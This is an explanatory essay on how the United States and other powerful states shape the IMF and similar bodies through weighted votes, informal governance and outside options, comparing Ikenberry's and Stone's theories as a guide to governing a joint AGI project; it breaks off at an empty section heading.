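# How powerful states informally control multilateral institutions, and what this predicts for an AGI consortium

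## What does it mean to control an international organization informally?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial crisis, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. It has 191 member states, and the United States holds 16.49 percent of the votes, more than any other member. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, an ordinary loan needs half of the votes. Under the formal rules, then, the United States needs substantial support from other members to approve or block a loan.

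Yet many people who study the Fund describe something close to American control. The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), described a back channel that lets the United States control the organization, and thought the Fund had tilted so far toward American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that US allies tend to get more favorable programs than other countries. This view is conventional but not unanimous. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith accept it in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, but point to a 2021 challenge by Copelovitch and Powers. If the conventional view is even roughly right, much of the American influence must come from something other than votes.

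### How the organization is built

The large international lenders, including the IMF, the World Bank and the regional development banks, share a basic design. Governments join by treaty. Each member of the IMF appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, and the Board of Governors holds all of the organization's powers. According to the IMF, this board normally meets once a year. That is too infrequent for managing a financial crisis, so the governors have delegated most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, who work at headquarters in Washington and meet several times a week.

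Below them is the secretariat, a permanent staff and management of about 3,100 people under a Managing Director, whom the Executive Board selects and can dismiss. The Managing Director chairs the board but votes only to break a tie. Management and staff still have influence because, as the IMF notes, the board works largely from papers they prepare. An executive director who wants a different loan has to argue against a proposal that already exists.

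The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each have their own director, while the other members share. One director represents the Netherlands, Belgium and 14 other countries, from Andorra to Ukraine, and must cast all their votes as a single block even if the countries disagree.

### Counting the votes

The IMF uses weighted voting, in which members' shares of the vote usually reflect how much money they put in. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, sets the formula. Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of the total and are split equally among members. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, which is its core financial commitment and broadly follows the size of its economy.

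The IMF (2025) listed members' votes as of April 30, 2025, in the appendices to its annual report. The United States had 831,394 of roughly 5.04 million votes, and Tuvalu had 1,477. Every member receives the same number of basic votes, about 1,450, which make up nearly all of Tuvalu's total but have almost no effect on the balance of power.

How much influence a 16.49 percent voting share gives depends on the majority a decision requires. By default, a decision needs a simple majority of the votes cast, but the IMF (2016) lists financial and constitutional decisions that need 70 or 85 percent of the total voting power.

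| Decision | Share needed | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans and most daily business | A majority of votes cast | Neither pass nor block alone |
| The interest rate on SDRs; suspending a member's voting rights | 70 percent of all votes | Block, with partners holding a little over 13.5 percent |
| Changing quotas; amending the Articles; selling gold; allocating SDRs; expelling a member | 85 percent of all votes | Block alone |

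An ordinary loan needs more than half the votes cast, and the American director has about 16.5 percent when every director votes. Adding Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom brings the total to 36 percent, and adding the groups that include Italy and Canada brings it to about 43.5 percent. The United States still needs other directors, such as those for the Dutch-Belgian group and for the Nordic and Baltic countries. Blocking a loan takes a coalition of about the same size.

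The United States can block an amendment to the IMF's Articles alone, because an amendment needs 85 percent of the vote and the other 190 members together hold 83.51 percent. No other country can do this. Japan and China together hold 12.22 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold a bit over 14 percent, and they would need more than 15 to block an amendment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has let its share fall over time so that new countries could join, while protecting its veto over major decisions.

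The US veto can block a change at the IMF even when no one votes against it. In 2023 the IMF's Board of Governors approved an increase in quotas, but it could not take effect without US participation, which required an act of Congress. By December 2025 Congress had not passed one, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked it to.

The written rules therefore give the United States strong control over the Fund's constitution, but they do not explain how it could get an ally a larger loan or easier terms, which is the sort of influence the studies describe.

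### Decisions without a vote

IMF directors rarely vote. In 1946 the Executive Board gave its chair the job of identifying the "sense of the meeting", and Rule C-10 of the Fund's regulations still requires the chair to ordinarily do this instead of holding a formal vote. Vote shares matter even so. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) defines the sense of the meeting as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry the question if the board did vote, so the chair has to estimate how a weighted vote would turn out.

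Malis and colleagues cite two earlier accounts of the same practice at the World Bank, where the United States holds about 16 percent of the votes. Leech and Leech (2006) described an informal running tally of the weighted votes behind the directors who speak on each side. A commission on the Bank's governance found in 2009 that the allocation of voting power was central to decisions even though votes were extremely rare.

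In the IMF's summaries of board meetings, "some" directors means five or six, "many" means ten to fifteen, and "most" means fifteen or more. These terms refer to the number of directors who share a view, regardless of their voting power. On the April 2025 figures, the eight directors with the most votes hold just over 52 percent of the total. The other seventeen would count as "most" but could still be outvoted, so the chair has to consider voting weights as well as the number of speakers.

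Directors on the losing side of such a count have little reason to force a ballot. They do better to bargain before the meeting, or to save their objections for something that matters more to them. (In the Board of Governors, any governor can demand a formal vote, under the IMF's *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*.)

The informal tally explains why large shareholders have influence even when nobody votes, but it doesn't explain control by the United States, whose share is 16.49 percent whether the count is informal or formal.

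### Informal governance

Formal governance is decision-making under an organization's written rules, through votes, committees, mandates and procedures. Governance outside those rules is usually called informal governance. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, defined it as "the systematic influence of unwritten rules, shared expectations or norms within international organizations", when these substantially modify or replace the treaty's provisions.

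In this definition, "systematic" requires a pattern that members have come to expect, so a single favor or lucky phone call doesn't count. "Substantially" excludes office customs that don't affect decisions. For example, a habit of letting the oldest director speak first would be unwritten and regular, but it would count only if it changed what the board decided.

An important unwritten rule governs how the Fund's leaders are chosen. Under the Articles, the Executive Board selects the Managing Director, who appoints the staff. By convention, though, European governments pick the Managing Director and the US Treasury picks the first deputy. *Gita Gopinath’s departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF* (2025), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the Fund, describes a recent case. When the first deputy, Gita Gopinath, left in August 2025, the IMF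 announced within a month that Daniel Katz, chief of staff to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, would succeed her. The first deputy has no voting share but helps run the staff whose papers the board reads.

In other cases, informal influence conflicts with a written rule. Members of the IMF promise in the Articles to refrain from all attempts to influence the staff in their work. Stone gives lobbying an organization's executive as one example of informal power, defined as the ability to get a desired outcome inside an organization, at some sacrifice, by going outside the normal channels. Powerful countries have better information and easier access to the right people, and other governments often defer to them on matters that don't affect those governments' key interests. Smaller states also have informal influence, but less of it. Stone argues that weaker members tolerate this inequality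 in return for a larger formal say in ordinary times than their power would otherwise earn them.

### Informal bodies, and action outside any body

The word "informal" also covers something quite different: organizations that are themselves informal. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, separate informality *within* institutions, such as the leadership convention at the IMF, from the informality *of* institutions such as the G7, the club of seven large advanced economies. (They add informality *around* institutions, meaning the loose networks of officials and experts who help to set agendas.)

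Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, distinguish informal organizations from formal ones. A formal organization is based on a treaty, has at least three member states, and keeps a permanent secretariat or something like one. An informal organization is a group of states that meets regularly and shares an idea of its purpose, but has no binding agreement or independent staff. Vabulas and Snidal treat the two types as parts of a spectrum with no sharp line between them. The G8, as the G7 was called during Russia's membership, was near the formal end of the informal range. It had carefully scripted summits and a regular group of officials who prepared for them, but its decisions were not legally binding. The Basel Committee, in which officials agree on standards for supervising banks, also has no legal authority and relies on national regulators to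 carry out its recommendations. Westerwinter and colleagues find that the number of informal organizations has grown quickly since the 1990s, faster than the number of formal ones.

States can use an informal club to steer a formal body, which is one reason people confuse the two. According to Stone, officials from the G7 countries gave the IMF continuous guidance from the early 1970s to the end of the 1990s. Together these countries held a majority of the Fund's votes, so the board usually adopted what they had agreed. The United States had the most say over the agenda and could gain more leverage by threatening to move a discussion to another group. As of April 2025, the seven countries held only about 41 percent of the votes, so they now need other members' support to approve even an ordinary loan. Stone saw the larger G20 taking over many of the G7's functions in the years around the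 2008 financial crisis, and expected it to be less pliable.

A state can also bypass both kinds of organization and act alone or with partners it chooses. This is not informal governance in Stone's sense, because the state is not bending any organization's procedures. Separate terms help because the two are easy to confuse. In both cases, a powerful state gets what it wants without winning a vote.

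An *override* happens when a leading state gets its way inside an organization through a departure from the ordinary rules. The leading state is the most powerful member in the organization's field of work, which much of the literature calls the "hegemon". In 1992, for example, Zimbabwe reversed its position at the UN Security Council after facing the threat of new IMF loan conditions for voting against a US-sponsored resolution on Iraq. Malis and colleagues take this example from Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland.

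A *bypass* occurs when a leading state acts outside the organization on a matter the organization handles. For example, in 2008 and 2009 the US Federal Reserve helped contain the financial crisis by supplying dollars to Europe and South Korea through currency swaps rather than through the IMF. The example is slightly awkward because the Federal Reserve is legally independent of the president, and the United States did not act as a single decision-maker.

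A powerful state can damage an organization by exerting too much influence within it or by bypassing it. In Stone's view, the IMF suffered from too much American influence. When the UN Security Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States bypassed it, which left the Council's rules intact but made it less relevant.

A state can bypass an organization because of its *outside option*, meaning what it could obtain without the organization. The United States issues the world's main reserve currency, so it can itself lend dollars to a government in trouble. Outside options can worsen, as this one did when Congress restricted the US Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund after the Treasury used it as a line of credit for Mexico in the crisis of the mid-1990s. A state can benefit from its outside option without using it, because the other members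 know it exists. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions (2026)*, a news report from that October, quotes the Treasury Secretary as warning that the IMF must speak up about global trade and financial imbalances "or risk being sidelined". Bessent reaffirmed American support for the Fund in the same statement, so he was pressuring it, not announcing that the United States would leave.

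A leading state also loses support, trust or members when it sets the rules aside, and this loss is the *legitimacy cost* of an override. The Congressional Research Service notes that developing countries that see the IMF as an American instrument may be slower to borrow from it or follow its advice. The Fund is then less useful to the United States too.

These distinctions now matter beyond finance and security because some proposals for building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work) would have several governments jointly own and oversee the project. Its members might learn as little about who controls it from its written voting rules as IMF members do from theirs.

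## Why would a leading state tie itself to rules?

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States, by far the strongest country after the Second World War, led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, its military alliance with Western Europe. This is puzzling because a state that can override an organization's rules, or bypass the organization, seems to have little use for rules. In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) asked why a country at the height of its power would accept limits on using it. He was equally puzzled that weaker countries would tie themselves more closely to a state that could dominate them.

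Ikenberry argues that a leading state ties itself to rules as part of a bargain with weaker states. The leading state limits its own power (*strategic restraint*), and in return weaker states go along with an order that suits it, even after its advantage has shrunk.

### How the bargain works

A major war destroys the old arrangements between states and leaves the winner with what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can use that power to dominate other states, winning each dispute by force or pressure. It can withdraw and leave them to settle the peace. Or it can try to build a lasting order that they will accept.

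Ikenberry argues in *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003) that domination has two drawbacks for a state that has won a war. The winner has to keep spending resources to enforce its will on states that resist. Domination also depends on a lead that will shrink as the other countries recover.

Weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate them or abandon them. If they expect the winner to decline, they may also do better to stay uncommitted and negotiate later. The winner therefore has to offer them something in return for agreeing now. Ikenberry thinks it offers limits on the arbitrary use of its power and a regular say in decisions.

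The winner and the weaker states can agree partly because they want their gains at different times. In a later preface, printed in the book's Polish edition, *Po zwycięstwie*, Ikenberry explains that the winner has more power than it needs for the moment and wants to turn some of it into future benefits, while the weaker states have to rebuild and want their gains soon. So the winner takes less than it could today, and the others accept institutions that will keep favoring it later.

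Every state would like the others to follow rules while it stays free, so they bargain over how much freedom each gives up. A leading state will give up little if it doesn't much care what the others do, or doubts that they will keep their promises. Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make a deal more likely, because the leading state can more easily wait for its rewards and the others have more to fear.

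### Low returns to power, and lock-in

The "returns to power" are what a state gains from being stronger than others. Ikenberry's model for limiting them is a domestic constitution. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it can't use the victory to shut its opponents out for good. The losers can accept the result because their losses are limited and probably temporary. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book, quotes its claim that stable political orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Ikenberry calls an international order of this kind constitutional, and contrasts it with orders that rest on a balance of power or on one state's dominance. Constitutional order is an ideal type, and Ikenberry says no actual settlement fully matches it.

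The winner also wants *lock-in*, meaning that other states stay committed to policies it likes after it has lost the power to impose them. Ikenberry cites the IMF as an institution that strengthens and prolongs American economic influence. The US veto over amendments to the Fund's Articles is a good example, since it has survived a fall in the US share of the votes.

Lock-in is supposed to work on the leading state too. As countries trade, plan and train together, each has more to lose by leaving the arrangements. Firms, officials and other groups that benefit also form coalitions against leaving. In Ikenberry's account, both effects grow with time, so a commitment that was easy to break at first may be very hard to break decades later.

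### Why democracies might be more believable

Any government can promise restraint, but others have to believe it. Ikenberry argues that democracies have an advantage in being believed, and his *Power and liberal order* (2005) gives reasons based on the United States. Many people take part in making American foreign policy, and they do much of it in the open, so other governments face fewer surprises. Foreign governments and groups can also try to influence the process through openings that Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities".

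I find the argument about surprises more convincing than the conclusion about commitment.

An open political system makes changes of course easier to foresee, but it doesn't prevent them. After the First World War, the US Senate rejected the treaty that would have taken the country into the League of Nations, and any election can bring in a president who dislikes earlier commitments. Ikenberry accepts that American presidents have considerable freedom to set foreign policy.

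### The settlement of 1945

After 1945, the United States hoped to unite Western Europe's states, support centrist democratic governments and build a barrier against communism, and it could not do this by force alone. European governments wanted American protection and some control over how the United States used its strength. The United States guaranteed their security through NATO and joined economic institutions whose rules applied to it as well. In exchange, West Germany and its neighbors joined an order centered on Washington.

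The United States gave up little by agreeing to rules, and Ikenberry writes that the actual restraints on its policy were minimal. Open trade and convertible currencies already suited the American economy, and the United States kept its right to use force alone outside Europe. Weighted voting, vetoes and escape clauses protected it inside the new institutions. The case shows that a leading state will join institutions on favorable terms, but it is weaker evidence that the institutions restrained it.

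In East Asia the United States made separate military pacts with Japan, South Korea and others, and no equivalent of NATO emerged. Ikenberry argues that the United States was dominant there but wanted less from the region than from Europe, so it had less reason to give up freedom of action. A wide gap in power therefore seems to favor a deal only if the leading state needs something that it can't get by pressure or by dealing with countries one at a time.

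The settlements of 1815 and 1919 went less far than the one in 1945. In 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain led an attempt to manage Europe through regular consultation among the great powers. Ikenberry thinks a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the undemocratic states involved could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended heavily on the personal views of Tsar Alexander. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and Ikenberry thinks an institutional bargain was within reach but failed because of President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and conflicts among the allies. Those may be good historical explanations, but they come from outside the theory, which leaves 1945 as its one clear success.

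The Soviet threat could also explain that success, since it gave the allies a strong reason to cooperate anyway. Ikenberry therefore emphasizes the 1990s. Many realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected the Western alliance to loosen once the threat had gone. Instead, NATO took in new members, and the allies did not band together against the United States.

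### Cheaper bargaining, or no better choice

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane offered a simpler reason for building institutions. States miss deals that would benefit them all because negotiating takes time and effort, they lack good information and each fears that the others will cheat. Institutions supply information and standard procedures, which make agreements easier to reach and monitor. As economies become more connected, states lose more by failing to coordinate, so they have more reason to accept rules.

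On this account, the leading state can build a predictable trading system out of self-interest, because the largest economy has a great deal to gain from one. Ikenberry accepts much of this but thinks Keohane's approach pays too little attention to unequal power. A small state may worry less about a large one cheating on a tariff agreement than about it walking away or using its full power to dominate.

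Both explanations suggest that members gain from joining. In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber argues that some members may lose, even though nobody forces them to sign. The states that want an institution may be able to go ahead without the others, and doing so can remove the status quo that the others preferred. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" and applies it to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

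Suppose a small country gains 10 a year from trade with two large neighbors. The neighbors then form a bloc, which leaves the small country with a gain of 7 if it joins and 4 if it doesn't. It joins voluntarily, but is 3 worse off than before. Membership satisfies the participation constraint only because the bloc made staying out worse. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, concludes that states able to remove the status quo in this way have more influence over an institution's design. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such bodies, but disputes the explanation for why the bodies have multiplied and grown stronger.

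Gruber's idea fits part of the 1945 story. The war had destroyed the status quo, and Ikenberry grants in a later preface that the weaker states had to rebuild and could not hold out for better terms. The disagreement is over how much the leading state has to concede. It may have to concede nothing if it can do nearly as well alone, but it has to offer protections if it needs willing partners. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that powerful states write legal safeguards into founding treaties because cooperation works less well without the voluntary participation of weaker states.

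### Can an institution bind a state that is strong enough to ignore it?

*The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller 2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions could bind a dominant state. It argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", a line Henry Nau quotes in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller 2002). On this view, an institution backed by a strong state can bind weaker members but is that state's instrument, while an institution independent of strong states has no means of binding them.

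On this view, the allies stayed with the United States after the Cold War because they shared its goals and did not expect it to attack them, so good relations sustained the institutions rather than resulting from them. Randall Schweller also pointed out that the supposedly restrained United States had been enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. The United States had resisted restraint earlier too. When the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua over US intervention there, the United States moved to end the court's jurisdiction over it.

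In the same exchange, Robert Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop a major power at the moment of decision if the power's leaders think their interests require breaking the rules. But in earlier years the institution may have affected what those leaders want and are able to do. West Germany did not build nuclear weapons partly because NATO had met many of its needs for security and status. Lower tariffs under the postwar trade agreement increased trade, which created domestic support for more of it. Still, Jervis found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on the United States, whose power and insularity let it resist much of this influence.

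Ikenberry replied in the 2003 article that critics overlook the disadvantages of acting alone. Other countries may be unable to stop the United States, but they can withhold help and make its policies harder to carry out. Ikenberry treated the Iraq war, which had begun that March, as a test of American restraint. The Bush administration went to the UN Security Council in September 2002 and later cited earlier UN resolutions to defend the invasion, which suggests that it valued the Council's approval. Still, it invaded without explicit authorization. Ikenberry acknowledged that a determined enough president can act alone despite the disadvantages.

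The later preface makes a more modest claim than the word "constitutional" suggests. Ikenberry writes that institutions may not bind the leading state completely, but they help to shape and limit how it uses its power, to degrees that vary by region and field. Ikenberry has also conceded that the early statements about continuity after 1989 were too strong. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry 2019) revisits the argument in light of the Iraq war, China's rise and what its abstract calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The more modest claim is easier to defend and closer to Schweller's position. On both views a leading state can break the rules, but they differ over how much it loses by doing so.

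### Telling binding from convenience

A leading state that follows rules it likes looks the same as one that the rules restrain. The difference should show when the state's interests diverge from the rules, or when its circumstances change.

| What happens | Expected if the rules bind | Expected if restraint is only convenient |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks something the leading state wants | It complies, or changes its plans at some cost | It ignores the rule or has it rewritten |
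| The leading state declines | Members keep to the rules at least as often | Members break the rules more often |
| A shared threat disappears | Members keep the institution and build on it | The institution weakens |
| Leaders hostile to the institution take office | Domestic groups and allies make leaving slow and costly | The state leaves quickly and loses little |

In answer to Jervis, Schweller proposed testing whether members keep following the rules as the leading state declines. This is a good test because a declining state can no longer enforce the rules by itself, so continued compliance must have some other source. But the test needs a long period of clear decline, and Schweller also noted that a defender of institutions can always reply that members would have broken the rules more often without the institutions.

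NATO's survival in the 1990s is evidence against the view that only a common enemy held the allies together. But it doesn't favor Ikenberry over Schweller, who can explain it by shared goals and trust. Leaders hostile to multilateral institutions provide a sharper test. Ikenberry predicted in 2003 that, if his theory was right, the United States would not fundamentally turn away from these institutions. Its withdrawals under Trump are hard to reconcile with that prediction.

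A single breach is harder to interpret, because a leading state might sincerely accept rules for ordinary business while expecting to set them aside in a crisis, and other members might join knowing this. The state would then comply for long periods and occasionally override the rules. That pattern would be unexpected if the rules fully bound the state or if it followed them only when convenient.

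## Why do the rules give way when the leading state's stakes are high?

In Randall Stone's theory, the other members join an organization expecting the leading state to usually obey the rules but set them aside in a crisis. They accept occasional overrides because the leading state might otherwise lose interest in the organization.

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) made an early version of this argument against two common views of international organizations. Governments keep giving these organizations authority, which is hard to explain if the organizations have escaped their members' control, as some critics think. Others see them as simply tools of powerful states, but that makes it hard to explain why weak states join. *Controlling Institutions* turned Stone's alternative into a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how actors choose when they anticipate one another's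 choices. The book applied the model to the IMF, the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade agreements and hears disputes about them.

### Three kinds of power

In Stone's definition, a state has *structural power* if it has an attractive alternative to working through the organization and its use of that alternative would harm other states. A state that could leave comfortably has little structural power if its departure would not harm the others. Stone thinks a state uses this power best when it never has to use it openly.

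*Formal power* consists of the votes, vetoes and other rights that an organization's rules give a member. It determines policy in ordinary times. *Informal power* is the ability to get results by bypassing the normal channels, for example by influencing what reaches the agenda, though doing so has drawbacks.

A state can have much more informal power than formal power. The United States has only about a sixth of the IMF's votes, but it has informal advantages such as a large diplomatic corps and the Fund's location in Washington. Stone compares it to a minority shareholder who controls a company by making more effort than the other owners. Most other governments leave the work to the United States because they don't expect its interests to clash with theirs often.

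### A promise that a strong state cannot make

Members of an organization may agree on a rule that later turns out badly for one of them. A small state that depends on the organization will usually comply anyway, because leaving would hurt it more than the rule does, so the others can trust its promise in advance. A state that could do nearly as well alone has less to lose by breaking the rule. The others know this, so they can trust its promise only if the rule is unlikely to hurt it badly.

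Members can't be sure that a powerful state will keep its promise to follow the rules when its stakes are high. Stone calls this a credibility problem, and weak states don't have it in the same way. Stricter wording would not solve it, because the powerful state would still have alternatives to working through the organization. Members can instead accept that the state will sometimes refuse to follow the rules, and let it do so inside the organization.

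### The exchange over time

The resulting bargain gives the leading state temporary control when its interests are strongly affected. In return, weaker states get a larger share of formal power in ordinary times than their capabilities would warrant.

The IMF's major shareholders broadly agree that the Fund should promote careful management of budgets and money, market reforms and open trade. The Fund also selects staff who share these aims, so the shareholders can leave most lending decisions to them. But when the United States has a strategic interest in a borrower that outweighs its interest in the Fund's economic goals, it intervenes, and the other leading members let it. Stone calls this arrangement "conditional delegation". On this account, the large shareholders argue less about what the rules should be than about when to make exceptions.

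The United States gains from keeping a case inside the IMF when its stakes are high. In an emergency, the IMF can raise more money and act faster than the American aid agency, and it can lend without the approval of Congress. An IMF that makes exceptions is therefore more useful to the United States, which has less reason to bypass it.

The members rarely write this bargain down. They don't need to, because powerful states will find ways to tilt an organization in their favor unless something prevents them, and the others only have to leave some of those ways open. Because the bargain is unwritten, members can disagree about which exceptions it covers.

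### The order of moves

The logic of the theory can be followed in four steps:

1. The members design the organization. They divide the votes, decide what to delegate and choose procedures that make informal interference cheap or expensive.
2. Events change how much the leading state cares about a particular decision.
3. The leading state accepts the ordinary outcome, overrides the rules and pays the cost, or uses its outside option.
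4. The other members stay or leave.

Each state looks ahead, and the weaker ones judge membership by what they expect to get from it overall, even allowing for the times the leading state overrides the rules. Losing one dispute therefore need not drive them out. Stone treats the design as an equilibrium, meaning that no state could do better if it alone changed its choice.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of an override, *c*, matters. All values are relative to the ordinary outcome, which counts as 0. On a routine loan, the leading state would gain 2 from getting its way inside the organization and nothing from acting outside it. In a crisis, it would gain 10 from getting its way inside and 4 from acting outside.

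| Decision | Accept the ordinary outcome | Override | Act outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine loan | 0 | 2 − *c* | 0 |
| Crisis loan | 0 | 10 − *c* | 4 |

If *c* is 1, the leading state overrides the rules both on the routine loan and in the crisis. If *c* is 3, it accepts the ordinary outcome on the routine loan and overrides in the crisis, where it nets 7. If *c* is 7, an override in the crisis would net only 3, so the state acts outside the institution. Members who want it to follow the rules on routine loans and stay inside during crises need *c* to be between 2 and 6.

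Stone makes the same point without numbers. Interference has to cost enough that it doesn't become routine, but if it costs too much the leading state may disengage, which makes cooperation worth less to everyone else. The other members' position also weakens as the leading state's outside option improves. If acting outside the institution were worth 7 to the leading state in the crisis, the highest workable cost would fall from 6 to 3. At 8 or more, no cost would both prevent routine interference and keep the leading state engaged.

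Weaker members, too, will participate only if it leaves them better off than staying out, which limits how far the leading state can go. *A theory of international organization* (2011), a chapter in Stone's book, defines legitimacy as this voluntary participation, which makes legitimacy easier to model and observe. But an organization can lose much of its members' trust before any of them leave. For example, a government that resents the IMF and borrows from it only as a last resort is still a member.

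### What makes an override cheap or expensive

Interfering usually hurts the leading state through bad publicity, according to Stone, so the damage depends on who makes the decision and who can see how they made it. The most important design choice is delegation, in which members hand decisions to a secretariat, a board or a court.

| Type of delegation | Who decides | How easily a leading state can interfere | Cost of an override |
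|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Managers and staff with discretion | It can approach a few officials in private | Low |
| Legislative | Representatives of the member states | The deliberations are open, but it can shape the agenda beforehand | Medium |
| Judicial | Judges or legal panels | They must give legal reasons, and pressure on them looks improper | High |

IMF lending decisions are among the easier ones for a powerful state to influence informally. The executive directors can't amend a loan proposal, because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. A government that can influence the proposal therefore has little need to persuade the board.

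Confidentiality added to this advantage because rules meant to keep governments out of the talks mainly excluded those with fewer contacts. In Stone's account of the 1990s and early 2000s, IMF staff did not show executive directors the briefs that set a negotiator's limits or the reports on how talks were going. Officials argued that a director who knew the staff's bottom line might reveal it to the borrower. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

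Secrecy also makes it hard to assign blame afterwards. *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, Stone's study for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, examined six crises between 1995 and 2001. The ordinary rules limited a country's borrowing to 300 percent of its quota. In urgent crises that threatened to spread, the Fund waived the limit, and the leading shareholders settled the amount informally, usually in a conference call among G7 deputy finance ministers. Even with access to highly classified material, Stone found it very difficult in some cases to reconstruct how they had reached the final figure. Stone recommended opening more of the Fund's records and argued that changes to formal procedures would do little for crisis management without greater transparency.

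Some of these departures from procedure may not have been overrides by the United States. In most of the six cases in the same study, American preferences did not differ much from those of the other G7 countries or from the strategy the Fund itself preferred. A small group on a conference call can also act faster than a full board and keep its plans from the markets. Some of the informality may have served speed and secrecy, even if it also made American influence easier.

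Delegating authority to courts has a drawback for weaker states too. A court can protect them from interference in a particular case, but it also enforces rules that may have favored strong states from the start. Developing countries vigorously resisted the WTO's more legalized dispute settlement system because they expected its panels to rule for them only rarely, and Stone thinks they were right.

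### Where the theory expects informal control

Stone predicts more informality where power is more unequal and where the leading state's interests are more volatile. A state far ahead of the rest tends to have the best alternatives to the institution. If its interests also shift suddenly, the members can't write a rule that will keep suiting it, so they need a way to make exceptions. Stone's example is the European Union, where governance is more informal in security policy than in trade.

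The theory predicts that as power spreads and several countries become able to manipulate an organization's agenda, its members can sustain close cooperation only if they make its procedures more transparent, legal and accountable. European integration remained limited for many years. In Stone's account, it deepened when the leading states' common interests became strong enough for them to accept more formal rules in the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991.

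Cooperation may also stall. The WTO began work in 1995 with many new rules, but Stone found no further progress on trade treaties by 2011. Brazil, India and China had led resistance to the rich countries' agenda, while the rich countries blocked progress on agriculture. Governments with good outside options were turning to bilateral and regional deals. The theory fits both the European and the WTO outcomes, so this prediction is harder to test than the one about unequal power.

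Stone predicts that members of a formal organization will rely more on its rules as power spreads. The rapid growth of informal organizations since the 1990s, which Abbott and Biersteker describe in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, doesn't contradict this, even though power was spreading in that period. Governments might create more clubs like the G20 while a body like the IMF comes to rely more on its written rules.

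The theory also predicts how much members will delegate. Many accounts explain delegation by the difficulty of negotiating and the risk that officials will pursue their own aims. Stone thinks weaker states worry more that the leading state will capture the organization, so they delegate a lot only where they expect to share that state's long-term goals. They have given the IMF considerable freedom because its large shareholders agree on the basics of economic policy. In trade, where conflicts of interest persist, members let the WTO judge disputes about existing rules but not make new ones. EU governments likewise gave the Union only a limited role in foreign policy.

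The theory predicts that the United States will intervene at the IMF to soften a loan's conditions, as a favor to a client government. It would do so only for countries that matter to it strategically, and only when they badly need the money. The theory also predicts that a country with influence in Washington will save it for an emergency, because the United States will want political concessions in return.

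A rival idea is that American companies lobby for extra conditions that benefit them, in which case US influence would make loans stricter. The 1997 crises in Indonesia and South Korea fit Stone's account poorly on this point. According to Stone's own study of IMF crises, the United States had a dominant part in setting the structural conditions of both programs, so it was evidently doing more than asking for leniency.

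### How this differs from strategic restraint

Stone and Ikenberry both think a leading state needs willing partners and has to offer them something in return. In both theories, the state accepts less influence over ordinary decisions than its power would allow. Both also think it can damage an organization it values by abusing its position.

They differ mainly on what happens when a rule blocks something the leading state badly wants. In his original theory, Ikenberry expects the state to comply, or at least to find that breaking the rule is slow and damaging. Stone expects it to override the rule and the other members to stay, as long as this doesn't happen too often. For Ikenberry, restraint is valuable because it holds even when it goes against the leading state's interests. Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, describes a smaller concession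 in Stone's theory, where the superpower gets weaker states to join by being willing to lose on matters of secondary importance to it.

The theories also differ on the purpose of written rules. Stone (2011), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Controlling Institutions*, argued that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules are generally designed to protect the weak. In Ikenberry's theory, the leading state also uses formal rules to lock in advantages it expects to lose. The American veto over amendments to the IMF's Articles fits Ikenberry's theory better, since it is a written rule that protects the strongest member.

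Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make states more likely to agree on institutions, and Stone expects it to make those institutions more informal. Both could be right about an organization such as the IMF, which has detailed rules and a dominant member that sometimes gets around them.

Schweller's proposed test, whether members keep following the rules as the leading state declines, can't easily distinguish Ikenberry's theory from Stone's. Ikenberry expects the rules to hold because states have become tied to them. Stone also expects formal rules to matter more as American structural power declines, because the United States has to act with greater restraint to keep the organization legitimate. A better test would be whether a leading state that is still strong follows a rule that hurts it. Even then, Ikenberry's later, more modest claim that institutions shape and limit power without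 fully binding it would allow for some overrides.

### One superpower, with one set of interests?

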